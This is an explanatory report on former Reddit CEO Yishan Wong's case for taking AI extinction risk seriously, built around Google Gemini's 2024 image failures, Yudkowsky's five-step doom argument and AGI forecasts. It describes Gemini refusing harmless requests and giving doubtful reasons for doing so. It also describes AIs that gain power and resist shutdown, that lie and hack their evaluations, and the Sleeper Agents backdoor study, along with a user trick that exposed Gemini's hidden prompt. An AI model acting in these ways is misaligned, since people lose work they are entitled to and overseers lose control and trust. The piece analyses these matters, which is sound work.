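# Yishan Wong's case for taking AI doom seriously

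## Who is Yishan Wong, and what has he written about AI danger?

Yishan Wong is an American software engineer and entrepreneur who ran Reddit, the discussion site, from 2012 to 2014. He comes to AI from outside the field, having spent his career on payment systems and social networks. On X, formerly Twitter, he has argued that the fear of advanced AI destroying humanity deserves a serious answer, and that the people who dismiss it have not given one. Wong did not originate this fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done more than anyone to spread it, has published papers since at least 2008 on how an AI much smarter than people could kill all of them, as the blogger Sean Goedecke points out.

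### A career in running platforms

Wong graduated from Carnegie Mellon University and worked from 2001 to 2005 as a senior engineering manager at PayPal, the online payments company. He and Elon Musk both belong to the "PayPal Mafia", Silicon Valley's name for the early PayPal staff who went on to start or fund many other companies. He moved to Facebook in 2005 and stayed until 2010. Reddit offered him its top job after three months of talks in late 2011. He says his friends greeted the offer with "uproarious laughter".

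Wong's most relevant job here was running Reddit, a collection of forums that its users set up and run. By 2012 some of the forums were nasty enough that people wanted to know what the new chief executive would do about them. Wong answered with a rule: "We will not ban legal content even if we find it odious." The rule was simple, and it left most of the hard decisions to the law. Ten years later he told Musk that any platform the size of Twitter ends up censoring, whatever its owner believes at the start. He seems to have changed his mind about how long such a rule can last.

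He left Reddit in November 2014, after the board declined to back his plan to move the office from San Francisco to cheaper Daly City. He said later that the stress of the job had already made him think about leaving. Sam Altman, then a member of Reddit's board and now the chief executive of OpenAI, announced the departure. In 2020 Wong founded Terraformation, a company that restores forests to slow climate change.

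None of this is AI research, which limits what his experience can support. Someone who has written rules for a very large site and watched what users and staff did with them has evidence about one kind of failure, in which everybody follows the policy and the result is still awful. That experience is relevant when Wong writes about the guardrails on a Google product. It is much less relevant to how a neural network might come to have goals of its own, or how fast AI will improve. Nothing at PayPal or Reddit would have taught him about those questions, so his posts on them have to be judged by the reasons they give.

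Wong's career does make it likelier that he means what he says, though it has no bearing on whether he is right. Outsiders often explain talk of AI catastrophe as marketing. Goedecke lists the usual versions: a publicity campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to push up the share prices of AI companies. Wong's own company plants trees, so the last explanation seems an odd fit for him.

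### The vocabulary

Wong writes for people who already follow arguments about AI, and he uses their terms without stopping to define them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. The second category includes cases where some people survive but never again have a say in what happens. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the danger from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes these three as the most cited living scientists in the field. The best-known account of what an AI catastrophe might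 look like is *AI 2027*, a website by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its scenarios, an AI quietly infects most people in the world's major cities with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the few survivors.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. People who worry about AGI usually do so because they expect superintelligence to follow soon after. The reason, according to Bensinger and colleagues, is that once computers can do a task at all, they tend not to stop at the human level. Their example is the board game Go, where within about a year programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.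 This shows that machines can pass through the human range quickly, but Go is a closed game with a clear winner, so it doesn't show whether they will do so in science or politics.

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, published in November 2026. The group expects that, on the current path, somebody will build an AI in 2027 that can match the staff of an AI laboratory at research. Such a system could work on its own successor, the successor could do the same, and each round might go faster than the one before. Researchers call this proposed mechanism recursive self-improvement.

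Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The word has an everyday use and a more ambitious one, and the two are easy to confuse. In the everyday use, as The Dispatch, an American magazine, explains it, a company first trains a model to predict the next word in a text. The result is closer to a jumble of the internet than a helpful assistant, so the company does further work to fit the model to what its users want. In the method that made ChatGPT a hit, human reviewers rank the model's responses, and the company then trains the model to produce more of the kind they ranked highly. The ambitious use concerns systems much smarter than the reviewers. It is far from clear that a reviewer who can judge an answer about cooking could also judge whether a superintelligence's plan is safe, and Bensinger and colleagues expect that such a system would very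 probably end up with the wrong goals.

"Doomer" is an informal and often mocking word for someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. Wong uses it too. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *machines of ruthless efficiency*, prefers to think of a spectrum. At one end are people who want to speed AI up at any cost, many of whom work at companies building or funding it. At the other are believers in what he calls "Capital-D-Doom", who expect AI systems to become superhuman at enough tasks to take control.

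Outside a fairly small circle, people still laugh at the doomer's end of that spectrum. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why the people protesting against data centres have so little to do with the people worried about extinction, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products sound powerful and draws attention away from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg thinks the researchers are sincere but declines to judge whether the predictions are true.

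The last term is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Goedecke dates the expression to around 2010. Estimates vary widely. Yudkowsky has put the odds that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1% to 40% as an example. Hinton has offered 10% over the next 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

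Such figures are hard to compare because they often refer to different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure of maybe 20% within a single year, but he was estimating the chance that misaligned AI stops a person from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement, war or other collateral damage. His higher figure over a shorter period therefore doesn't mean that he thinks extinction is more likely.

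This spread also means Wong, a former Reddit executive, should have his lack of credentials count less against him than if he were contradicting a consensus among specialists. Some of the most eminent people in the field are on his side, though their confidence varies widely.

### The posts

Wong's known writing on AI danger consists of posts on X, and there are not many of them:

- 15 April 2022: a thread to Elon Musk about content moderation, with a remark about AI in passing.
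- 23 February 2024: a thread on the failure of Gemini, Google's AI model, to produce sensible pictures of historical people.
- January 2025: a numbered summary of his position on AI doom.
- November 2025 and January 2026: shorter posts.

He has also written a thread about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and has forecast when AGI will arrive. Some of the posts are only partly archived and break off mid-sentence. Posts on X are also poorly suited to setting out premises. When a step in the reasoning is missing, Wong may have skipped it or written it in text that wasn't archived.

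The 2022 thread was about Musk, and it drew far more on Wong's career than on any view about AI. Musk had just made a hostile bid for Twitter and had explained at the TED conference how he would run it. Techdirt's *Elon Musk Demonstrates How Little He Understands About Content Moderation* compared his ideas to what the founders of social media said in the early days. *Former Reddit CEO says that if Musk takes over Twitter* (Mitra, 2022) dates Wong's thread to the Friday of that week. Wong told Musk that he was in for "a world of pain". His main reason, as Business Insider summarised it, was that Musk wanted to restore the free speech of the "Old Internet" on a web that no longer worked that way. Wong argued that because anyone can now post anything at any time, a platform as large as Twitter eventually has to censor.

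In a thread about moderation, Wong remarked that AI models make "inhumane/dystopian judgments" that nobody can appeal. He was complaining about how software treats people, not warning about human extinction. But the remark shows that he had misgivings about handing decisions to AI seven months before ChatGPT came out, and that they came from the kind of work he knew.

The earliest thread found in which Wong discusses the larger danger dates from February 2024, after a year in which ChatGPT spread and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. His posts don't show whether he formed his view during that public debate or had already held it for years.

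### How the posts reached other readers

Both long threads reached well beyond Wong's followers, mostly because each was tied to a story already in the news. The 2022 thread went viral, and the press covered it within days, with headlines about Musk and a former chief executive of Reddit. A news digest that groups social-media posts under related articles listed it beneath the Techdirt piece, where people reading about the Twitter bid would see it as one reaction among others.

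The Gemini thread spread in a similar way. Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says* brought it to readers of financial news, and the Chinese-language site of TradingView, a market-charting service, also carried the story. (The posts are dated 23 February in that story and 24 February in the digest, which a time zone difference would explain.) Benzinga's article left out much of the thread. It reproduced two of the posts and paraphrased others, then moved on to what Edward Snowden thought people should be angry about and Musk's promotion of his own chatbot, Grok.

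Newsletters covered the quarrel over Gemini more fully. *the gemini incident continues*, which appeared on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's ideas have long had a following, reprinted an entire thread by Colin Fraser as by far the most positive reaction from anyone who was not an AI ethicist, and as a sign of how people at Google had probably been thinking. Readers of such newsletters could follow a whole argument on X without an account there. Benzinga's readers got Wong's opening claim, that nearly everyone had missed the real problem with Gemini, and a few sentences about the robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

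## What did he conclude from the failure of Google's Gemini?

Wong concluded that Google had probably given Gemini a sensible instruction and got results it had not foreseen, and that this should worry people much more than the politics of the pictures. He seems to have been mostly right about the instruction, but it is much harder to draw a conclusion about superintelligence from the episode.

### The pictures

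Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024, and about three weeks later users began posting the results. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (Douthat, 2024) lists Vikings, ancient Romans, American founding fathers and couples in 1820s Germany among the people Gemini struggled to draw accurately. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reports that the chatbot also drew racially diverse Nazis and seemed to refuse every request for a picture of a white man.

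Simple requests produced these pictures again and again, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and followed the affair closely, stressed. In its first statement, reported by 9to5Google, Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark" on historical scenes but called the diversity of its pictures "generally a good thing". Within days the company stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

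### How a request became a picture

Image models tend to draw the most common version of whatever a user asks for. If most of the pirates in the training pictures are white, nearly all the pirates the model draws will be white. Companies try to correct for this by adding words to the request before the image model receives it. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also rewrote users' requests, but Google did so far more, including for requests where it made no sense.

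The most detailed account comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, who interviewed unnamed Google employees. He despises the company's diversity policies and says so in nearly every paragraph, so his adjectives need discounting. The outline of the process is still specific enough to follow. Suppose a user types "show me an auto mechanic":

1. Gemini recognises a request for a picture and passes it to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such requests.
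2. The smaller model turns one mechanic into several: an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
3. The image model checks the new text against Google's rules on matters such as self-harm and pictures of real people. It then draws the mechanics and checks the pictures as well.
4. The user gets the pictures, without the text that produced them.

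The smaller model had learned to do this from examples written by yet another language model, which worked from a pages-long statement of Google's aims for diversity. One person close to the project told Solana that the team spent "probably half" of its engineering hours on this.

Variety is harmless when the request is for a mechanic, and arguably better than five white men in a row. But apparently no step in the process checked whether variety made sense for the request. When the request is for a German soldier of 1943, the same steps produce an Asian woman in a Nazi uniform.

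Users found a way to read the hidden words. One asked for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says" and left the request unfinished. The rewriting step added "black african" to the end, and the image model put those words on the king's sign. This worked because the image model received the user's words and Google's words as a single piece of text, with nothing to mark where one ended and the other began. Databases can have the same weakness, which lets an attacker type a command into a web form and have the database run it. The sign is better evidence than the interviews in one respect, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or politics.

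### What Google said

Google published its explanation on 23 February, the day Wong posted his thread. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Google has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. But he said that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get just that.

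He gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Mowshowitz found the statement disingenuous because Raghavan said little about how the refusals came about and didn't explain how a company with Google's resources could have missed this.

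### The thread

Wong told people obsessing over "woke/DEI" (DEI refers to corporate diversity, equity and inclusion policies) that they had missed a "much, MUCH bigger problem". He allowed that Google might have had the right idea when it designed Gemini's guardrails. According to Benzinga's summary, his point was that such rules can backfire in ways nobody predicts.

Mowshowitz called the thread popular and described it as giving Google "maximal benefit of the doubt". If Google did not intend to put a diverse cast into Nazi uniforms, the problem is much bigger than it looks. An innocent mistake is normally less bad than a deliberate one, but Google could reverse a deliberate choice by changing its mind. If it got these pictures from the plainest of requests without wanting them, it doesn't fully control its product.

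Wong used Isaac Asimov's robot stories as an illustration. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, in order of priority: they may not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves. In the plot Wong described, the robots do something unexpected and sometimes frightening, and people ask whether the robots are trying to kill them, but they turn out to have been following their programming all along. In the later novels, the robots arrive at a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity as a whole above any individual, and conclude that irradiating the Earth would be a good idea because it would make people leave and settle the galaxy.

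The comparison with Asimov's robots is a vivid illustration, but it isn't evidence, because Asimov needed his laws to go wrong in order to have stories. The parallel is also looser than it looks, because a robot that derives a new law from its old ones has reasoned its way past its instructions, whereas Gemini's rewriting step added the words Google had set it up to add.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Wong made the broader claim that any comic large-scale error by AI is evidence that we cannot align or control it. This may be strictly true, but the evidence could be very weak. Its strength depends on how much more likely such errors are if alignment is impossible than if it is possible and companies are careless. Careless companies ship embarrassing products in either case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can be controlled, and that a fiasco like Gemini's was 99% likely if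 it can't be and 95% likely if it can. After seeing the fiasco, that person should think there is about a 51% chance that it can't. And if blunders count as evidence for Wong's view, then every time an AI model does as people ask has to count as evidence against it.

### Did Google do it on purpose?

Many of the people who replied to Wong rejected his starting assumption. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) put their case well. It argued that the behaviour was "deliberately engineered", because no unguided process would learn exactly what Nazi uniforms looked like and also depict the soldiers wearing them as African. This is a good argument that somebody added an instruction about diversity, which Google admits, but it doesn't show that anybody wanted Gemini to produce those images.

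Several former employees made a similar charge, blaming the fiasco on a culture that puts diversity ahead of excellence, Block and Reingold (2024) reported for The Free Press in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*. One was Shaun Maguire, who spent three years as a partner at Google's investment arm. Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024) quotes him as saying that a company with a broken culture will "keep creating broken products". Maguire was an investor there, so he was describing the company rather than Gemini's design. A broken product is also normally one that doesn't do what its makers wanted, which is close to what Wong was assuming.

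Solana's reporting weakens Wong's argument more. People close to the project told him that somebody had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch, and that the team knew it was making even innocuous results worse. If so, some people at Google foresaw the failure, and the company released the product anyway. Yet Solana found nobody who could name a person responsible, and he thinks no one is in charge at Google, which doesn't fit well with a deliberate plan.

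A writer who had left Google the month before gave a gentler account in Good Tech Things' *The end is Gemi-nigh*, describing the company's staff as smart people with no malicious agenda who "live in deathly fear of screwing up a good thing". The writer asks why Google admitted the problem at once and disabled the feature if its staff were a cabal determined to rewrite history. This is a decent argument against a plot, but it doesn't rule out carelessness, or that the company was so afraid of one kind of complaint that it stopped watching for the opposite kind.

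Mowshowitz guessed that some people hadn't fully realised what the pictures would look like and some hadn't realised how the public would react. He thought no mixture of the two would be comforting, because if Google did intend the result, the people choosing how an AI should behave had chosen badly, and technical skill at alignment wouldn't have helped. That is a fair point, but Wong's lesson depends on a gap between what Google wanted and what it got. Without that gap, the problem becomes who gets to write the instructions.

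Most likely, Google intended the diversity rule, did not intend the images of Nazis, and had enough warning to foresee them. This account is compatible with Wong's assumption, but not with the claim that "nobody could have predicted this."

### Does it have anything to do with extinction?

Specialists in AI ethics mostly study harms caused by current AI systems, such as treating one group worse than another. A critic of Wong could say that Gemini's pictures belong entirely to that subject and have no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky had complained that people were using "alignment" for "systems that scold users", and half-seriously proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name for what he cared about.

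Mowshowitz agreed that people confuse the two and thought this was terrible. He feared, among other things, that if the public comes to associate every restriction on AI with Black Vikings, it might also reject the restrictions meant to prevent far worse things. But he thought the main lessons were about how people direct and control AI, an ability that both fields need.

He also saw a more direct connection, through deception. Google's hidden rewriting misled the user about what the image model had received and misled Gemini about what the user had asked for. Gemini also gave doubtful reasons for refusing requests. It declined to draw a white drill rapper on the grounds that the music had its roots in specific communities, but Mowshowitz was sure it would have refused a white subject whatever the music's origins. He compared this with the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which researchers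 trained a model to behave differently when a trigger appeared. The model turned out to be deceptive in ways they hadn't trained. For example, it would call the moon landing fake after the researchers told it that this answer would get it deployed.

This is the most interesting but least secure part of his case. He offers no test of whether Google's rewriting made Gemini more deceptive at other tasks. A chatbot's false explanation may also just be a bad guess about how it works. Mowshowitz grants Yudkowsky's point that a dangerous AI would figure out how to deceive without learning it from Google.

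### Wasn't it easy to fix?

Google improved parts of Gemini within days, and people readily proposed better designs. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's work on the subject, suggested starting with whether the user wants history or a "dream world" version of it, and providing that. Mowshowitz proposed leaving the request unchanged and asking the text model how often one would expect to see a given kind of person in that setting. He suspected that he and one engineer could get a version working in a day.

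Wong distinguished between two standards for a "working" filter. One that gets about 99% of ordinary requests right is not so hard to build, and is good enough for pictures of mechanics. It is incredibly hard to build one that is right 99.99% of the time, at little extra cost, when users are trying to break it.

His answer to the objection was that an easy fix is no use unless somebody applies it. Alignment techniques, he wrote, "only work if they work in practice, as actually implemented". Google had a reputation for holding products back until they were ready, but it rushed out Gemini Advanced, its paid version, and announced the next model a week later. Mowshowitz thought that any safety plan that relies on companies not making stupid mistakes will fail, because Google, a very capable company, had made one.

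This is persuasive as a claim about companies. But the mistake was public and did little harm, so Google could switch the feature off and try again, which is how most engineering improves. Mowshowitz called it "the best kind of disaster" for this reason. His reply applies to extinction only if some future mistake leaves nobody able to try again. That is a premise of the doomer argument, and it needs evidence other than Gemini.

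### Whose failure was it?

Much of the Gemini affair was a specification failure, in which the system followed instructions that did not express what their author wanted. The image model drew a Black medieval king because the text it received specified one. One of Mowshowitz's readers called the incident an example of perfect alignment, in which the AI did as Google told it and only the public reaction was a surprise. That is about right for the image model, but as a description of Gemini as a whole it omits that the user had asked for something else and that Google said it had wanted the user to get what they asked for.

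A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, connected the pictures to "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent. The reader added that when people do this, it is sometimes called malicious compliance. The user had asked only for "a pope", and an Indian woman could become pope someday. But the pictures came about because one model added some words and another drew them, without any part of Gemini searching for a loophole.

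The refusals are harder to classify. Mowshowitz believed that Google had trained Gemini to treat a large class of requests as harmful, in which case some of the refusals also came from bad instructions. But Raghavan said the model had become more cautious than Google intended. If he was right, it had learned a broader habit than its trainers meant to teach, and nobody could have found the mistake by reading the instructions. That kind of failure is much closer to what alignment researchers worry about than the Viking images are.

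In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot Musk had promoted as a truthful alternative during the Gemini affair, posted antisemitic remarks and invoked Hitler. The posts came after a change, reported by The Verge, involving the words "politically incorrect". A contributor to a message-board thread, *Overnight, Google Gemini becomes a know-it-all a-hole*, cited that report and called the episode an example of "intentional and focused malfeasance". People had made the same accusation against Google, with the politics reversed. It has the same weakness in both cases, because someone can want a chatbot to be less polite without wanting it to praise Hitler.

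If this secondhand account is right, Grok supports Wong's argument better than Gemini does. Anyone who saw the words "black african" in the request could have predicted Gemini's picture, but nobody could have predicted Hitler as confidently from the words "politically incorrect", because Grok had to supply that part itself. Both cases also support Wong's advice to set aside the quarrel over "woke" AI, since companies with opposite politics both released models that produced Nazi-related output.

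Neither case supports much of a conclusion about superintelligence. Gemini's text model had roughly accurate information about what Vikings looked like, but Google's rewriting step bypassed it. A more capable system told to show a range of people should be better at recognising that the German army of 1943 was an exception. Failures of this kind should therefore become rarer as AI improves, which weakens the case for treating Gemini as a small-scale model of AI doom. The doomer argument is mostly about a system that understands what people meant and pursues something else. The Gemini pictures are little evidence for or against that, and tests on the models of 2026 bear on it much more directly.

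Better models would not remove the human part of the failure. According to Solana, thousands of people worked on separate pieces of Gemini and rarely spoke to one another, and when other teams tried to help, the people in charge lost or ignored their efforts. A laboratory building superintelligence could be just as rushed and divided, and it would have to write instructions for a far more powerful system.

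## What does he believe about AI doom, and how soon does he expect AGI?

Wong believes nobody has properly answered the case for AI doom, and he expects AGI to arrive in 2027. He stated the two beliefs about a year apart. Few of his own reasons for either are still available, so this report has to take most of the reasoning from the people whose views he pointed to.

### The summary of January 2025

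On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's similar model, o1, and cost far less to use. During the argument that followed on X, Wong sent another user a numbered summary of his position. His first point was that he had heard no "cogent argument" against the "canonical" doomer argument, by which he meant the views closest to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Kat Woods. The archived text breaks off there, so any later points that qualified the first are missing.

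Someone can think an argument has no good answer and still doubt its conclusion, because long arguments about unprecedented events often fail for reasons nobody thought of beforehand. Wong's surviving posts don't give a p(doom), so he could be close to certain of doom or think the chance is one in ten.

Yudkowsky is close to certain of doom. *AGI Ruin*, his best-known statement of the case, is a numbered list from 2022 of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He would settle for an AI that did something useful enough to protect the world and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, even if it didn't share every human value. He thinks even a significant chance of "there being any survivors" is too difficult to achieve. But he thinks it is possible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turned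 out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Woods co-founded Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation, and is better known for spreading the argument than for developing it. She writes short posts and memes for people who would not read Yudkowsky's list, and she has called for a pause in building more powerful AI. Wong's mention of both Woods and Yudkowsky suggests that he had a general position in mind rather than one particular text.

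The word "canonical" is questionable too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to. They have looked for one because critics accuse the company they run, Mechanize, of helping to destroy the world. They think *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, comes closest, but that book appeared in September 2025, eight months after Wong's summary.

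The delay matters less because the book's ideas were old. In his blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called a draft of the book the clearest presentation of beliefs that Yudkowsky had been developing for a quarter of a century. The book is a fair guide to the outline of what Wong was endorsing, though not to what he thinks of any particular step in its argument.

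### The argument in five steps

The argument below belongs to Yudkowsky and Soares.

1. AI can become far more capable than people. Human ability is not a natural ceiling. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, with nothing from people except the rules, and soon passed everything humans had worked out about the game. Yudkowsky expects AI to do the same in science and engineering. The result, in Aaronson's summary, would be something like what humans did to the earlier hominids.

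2. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. Researchers call this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal. Aaronson gives a human version, which is that having a PhD doesn't make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. A superintelligence would know what its makers wanted, but it wouldn't have to care.

3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that the trainers intended. Nobody writes a modern AI's goals into it line by line. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and many different goals could lead to the same good scores. Yudkowsky's usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who left many surviving children. It produced people who understand this perfectly well and use contraception. It also gave them a taste for sugar, because sugar carried energy, and they went on to invent sweeteners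 with no calories.

4. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain power and resist correction. This is instrumental convergence. A reader of Aaronson's blog observed that making paperclips and curing disease would both go better with a large industrial base and research in materials science. The reader meant this as an objection to orthogonality, but Aaronson replied that it sounded a lot like instrumental convergence, another of the doomers' central beliefs. An AI also can't make paperclips or cure disease after somebody switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to prevent that. It wouldn't need to hate anybody.

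5. There may be no second try. Engineers normally get a new machine right by first getting it wrong. Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", when a system first becomes able to kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems are useful only if the results still hold for the stronger one, and a system that knows it is weak has a reason to behave well until it isn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They mean this literally, and they expect it to happen even without a badly written instruction like the one behind Gemini's failure with pictures.

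The conclusion depends on every step. If training reliably instilled the intended goals, a superintelligence could be very powerful and still do what its makers hoped. If people got a second try, they could survive a bad first attempt and learn from it. Being as sure of the conclusion as Yudkowsky (99.5%) or Soares ("above 95 percent") therefore takes great confidence in every step. Someone who treats the five steps as independent has to be about 99.9% sure of each to reach Yudkowsky's figure. At 90% for each step, the total is 59%, and at 80% it is 33%. Yudkowsky dislikes this kind of calculation because people tend to judge each step on its own, when they should ask how likely it is if the earlier ones are true. Still, the arithmetic shows how Wong could find each step convincing and be much less certain than Yudkowsky.

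Aaronson is in roughly that position. He doesn't know whether goals and abilities are separate in the sense that will matter in practice, and he suspects that the book's story of self-replicating nanotechnology covering the Earth within days leaves out some practical bottlenecks. But he notes that AI systems have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky warned decades ago. He came away convinced that governments should be more cautious.

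Yudkowsky's institute asks for much more than caution. Bensinger and colleagues write that the main way they see to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all. Wong doesn't ask for that in any of his surviving posts, and agreeing with Yudkowsky about the danger doesn't commit him to it.

### DeepSeek and the speed of copying

Whether the five steps are valid doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. The date matters because it limits how long people have to solve alignment first, and some of those working on it don't think they are close. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Goedecke quotes the post in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed the researcher's claim and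 said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His colleague Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate".

It also matters how quickly everyone else catches up with the leader. *AGI Ruin* argues that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. Wong's thread on DeepSeek is directly relevant to how quickly others catch up, though it was about competition rather than extinction.

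The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Wong thought the better comparison was Google in about 2004. Google had found ways to run enormous computations on large numbers of cheap computers, and it published papers on some of its methods, which other engineers used to build their own versions. DeepSeek likewise published a paper on how it had trained R1 and let anyone download the model, whereas the Soviet Union didn't share the plans for its rocket. Wong predicted that an American company would match DeepSeek's savings within three to six months.

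Those savings were large, though smaller than many people thought. According to *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week*, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces) for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. OpenAI's price was nearly 30 times higher, but it included whatever profit OpenAI was making.

People were most alarmed by the claim that R1 cost $5.5 million to create. Mowshowitz explained in one instalment of *DeepSeek*, his series on the affair, that this was the market price of the computing time used to train V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had used its own cluster of chips, which cost a lot more than $5.5 million to assemble. Some improvement was due anyway. Another instalment of *DeepSeek* relays an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better algorithms were already making training about four times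 more efficient each year. At that rate, a nearly 30-fold saving would take a little under two and a half years.

Wong was right about price, and if anything too cautious. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $4.40 per million output tokens, twice what DeepSeek charged but about a fourteenth of the price of o1. In April 2025 Elon Musk's xAI began selling access to Grok 3 mini, also a reasoning model, for 50 cents, less than a quarter of R1's price. It is harder to tell whether either company matched DeepSeek's savings on training, since neither published what its model had cost. American companies did worse with models that anyone can download. In mid-2025 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, judged that three Chinese organisations had released obviously more useful ones than any American company.

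Andreessen's comparison of DeepSeek to Sputnik has held up better than Wong might have expected, though not in the way Andreessen meant it. In January 2026, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought that DeepSeek had mostly drawn attention to what was going to happen anyway, and pointed out that the United States was already close to reaching space when Sputnik went up. The United States launched its own satellite just under four months after Sputnik, a gap that would have fitted Wong's forecast.

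Fast copying should worry anyone who accepts the doomer argument. If a rival can reproduce a breakthrough within months, a company that stops to check its work gives everyone else very little extra time.

### AGI in 2027

In January 2026 Wong wrote that AGI in US laboratories was "on track to emerge in 2027". What survives of the post includes neither a definition of AGI nor a probability, and "on track" leaves room for delay. Other forecasters have been more specific:

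- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2029.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.
- Ege Erdil, one of the three critics from Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He was speaking in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in the same month.
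- The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

Wong's date is the earliest of these, but the 23-year gap between him and the median expert is partly due to the panel's stricter milestone, which required AI to master every occupation. If AI outdid nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer in 2027 but was still a mediocre negotiator, many people would say that AGI had arrived, but the panel's milestone would not have been met. Patel and Erdil are easier to compare, since both were talking about AI that surpasses the best experts. Patel expects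 it by 2030, and Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely to produce it before 2029.

The forecasts were also made at different times. Patel had recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics during 2026. The institute's panel answered before most of those advances, so its members might give earlier dates now. Wong wrote before any of them. The advances make his forecast look less eccentric than it did at the time, but they don't show that he had better reasons than the panel.

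The AI Futures Project's forecast of an AI that can do a researcher's job in 2027 is the closest match to Wong's date, but that ability is narrower than AGI. A system could match a laboratory's research staff and still be worse than a competent person at plenty of other jobs. The narrower ability may matter more for Yudkowsky's argument, because recursive self-improvement depends on it.

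## Has the doomer argument gone unanswered?

Critics had published detailed objections to the doomer argument nearly two years before Wong said he had heard no cogent one, and they have published many more since. These objections are strong against the claim that doom is nearly certain but weak against the claim that it is possible.

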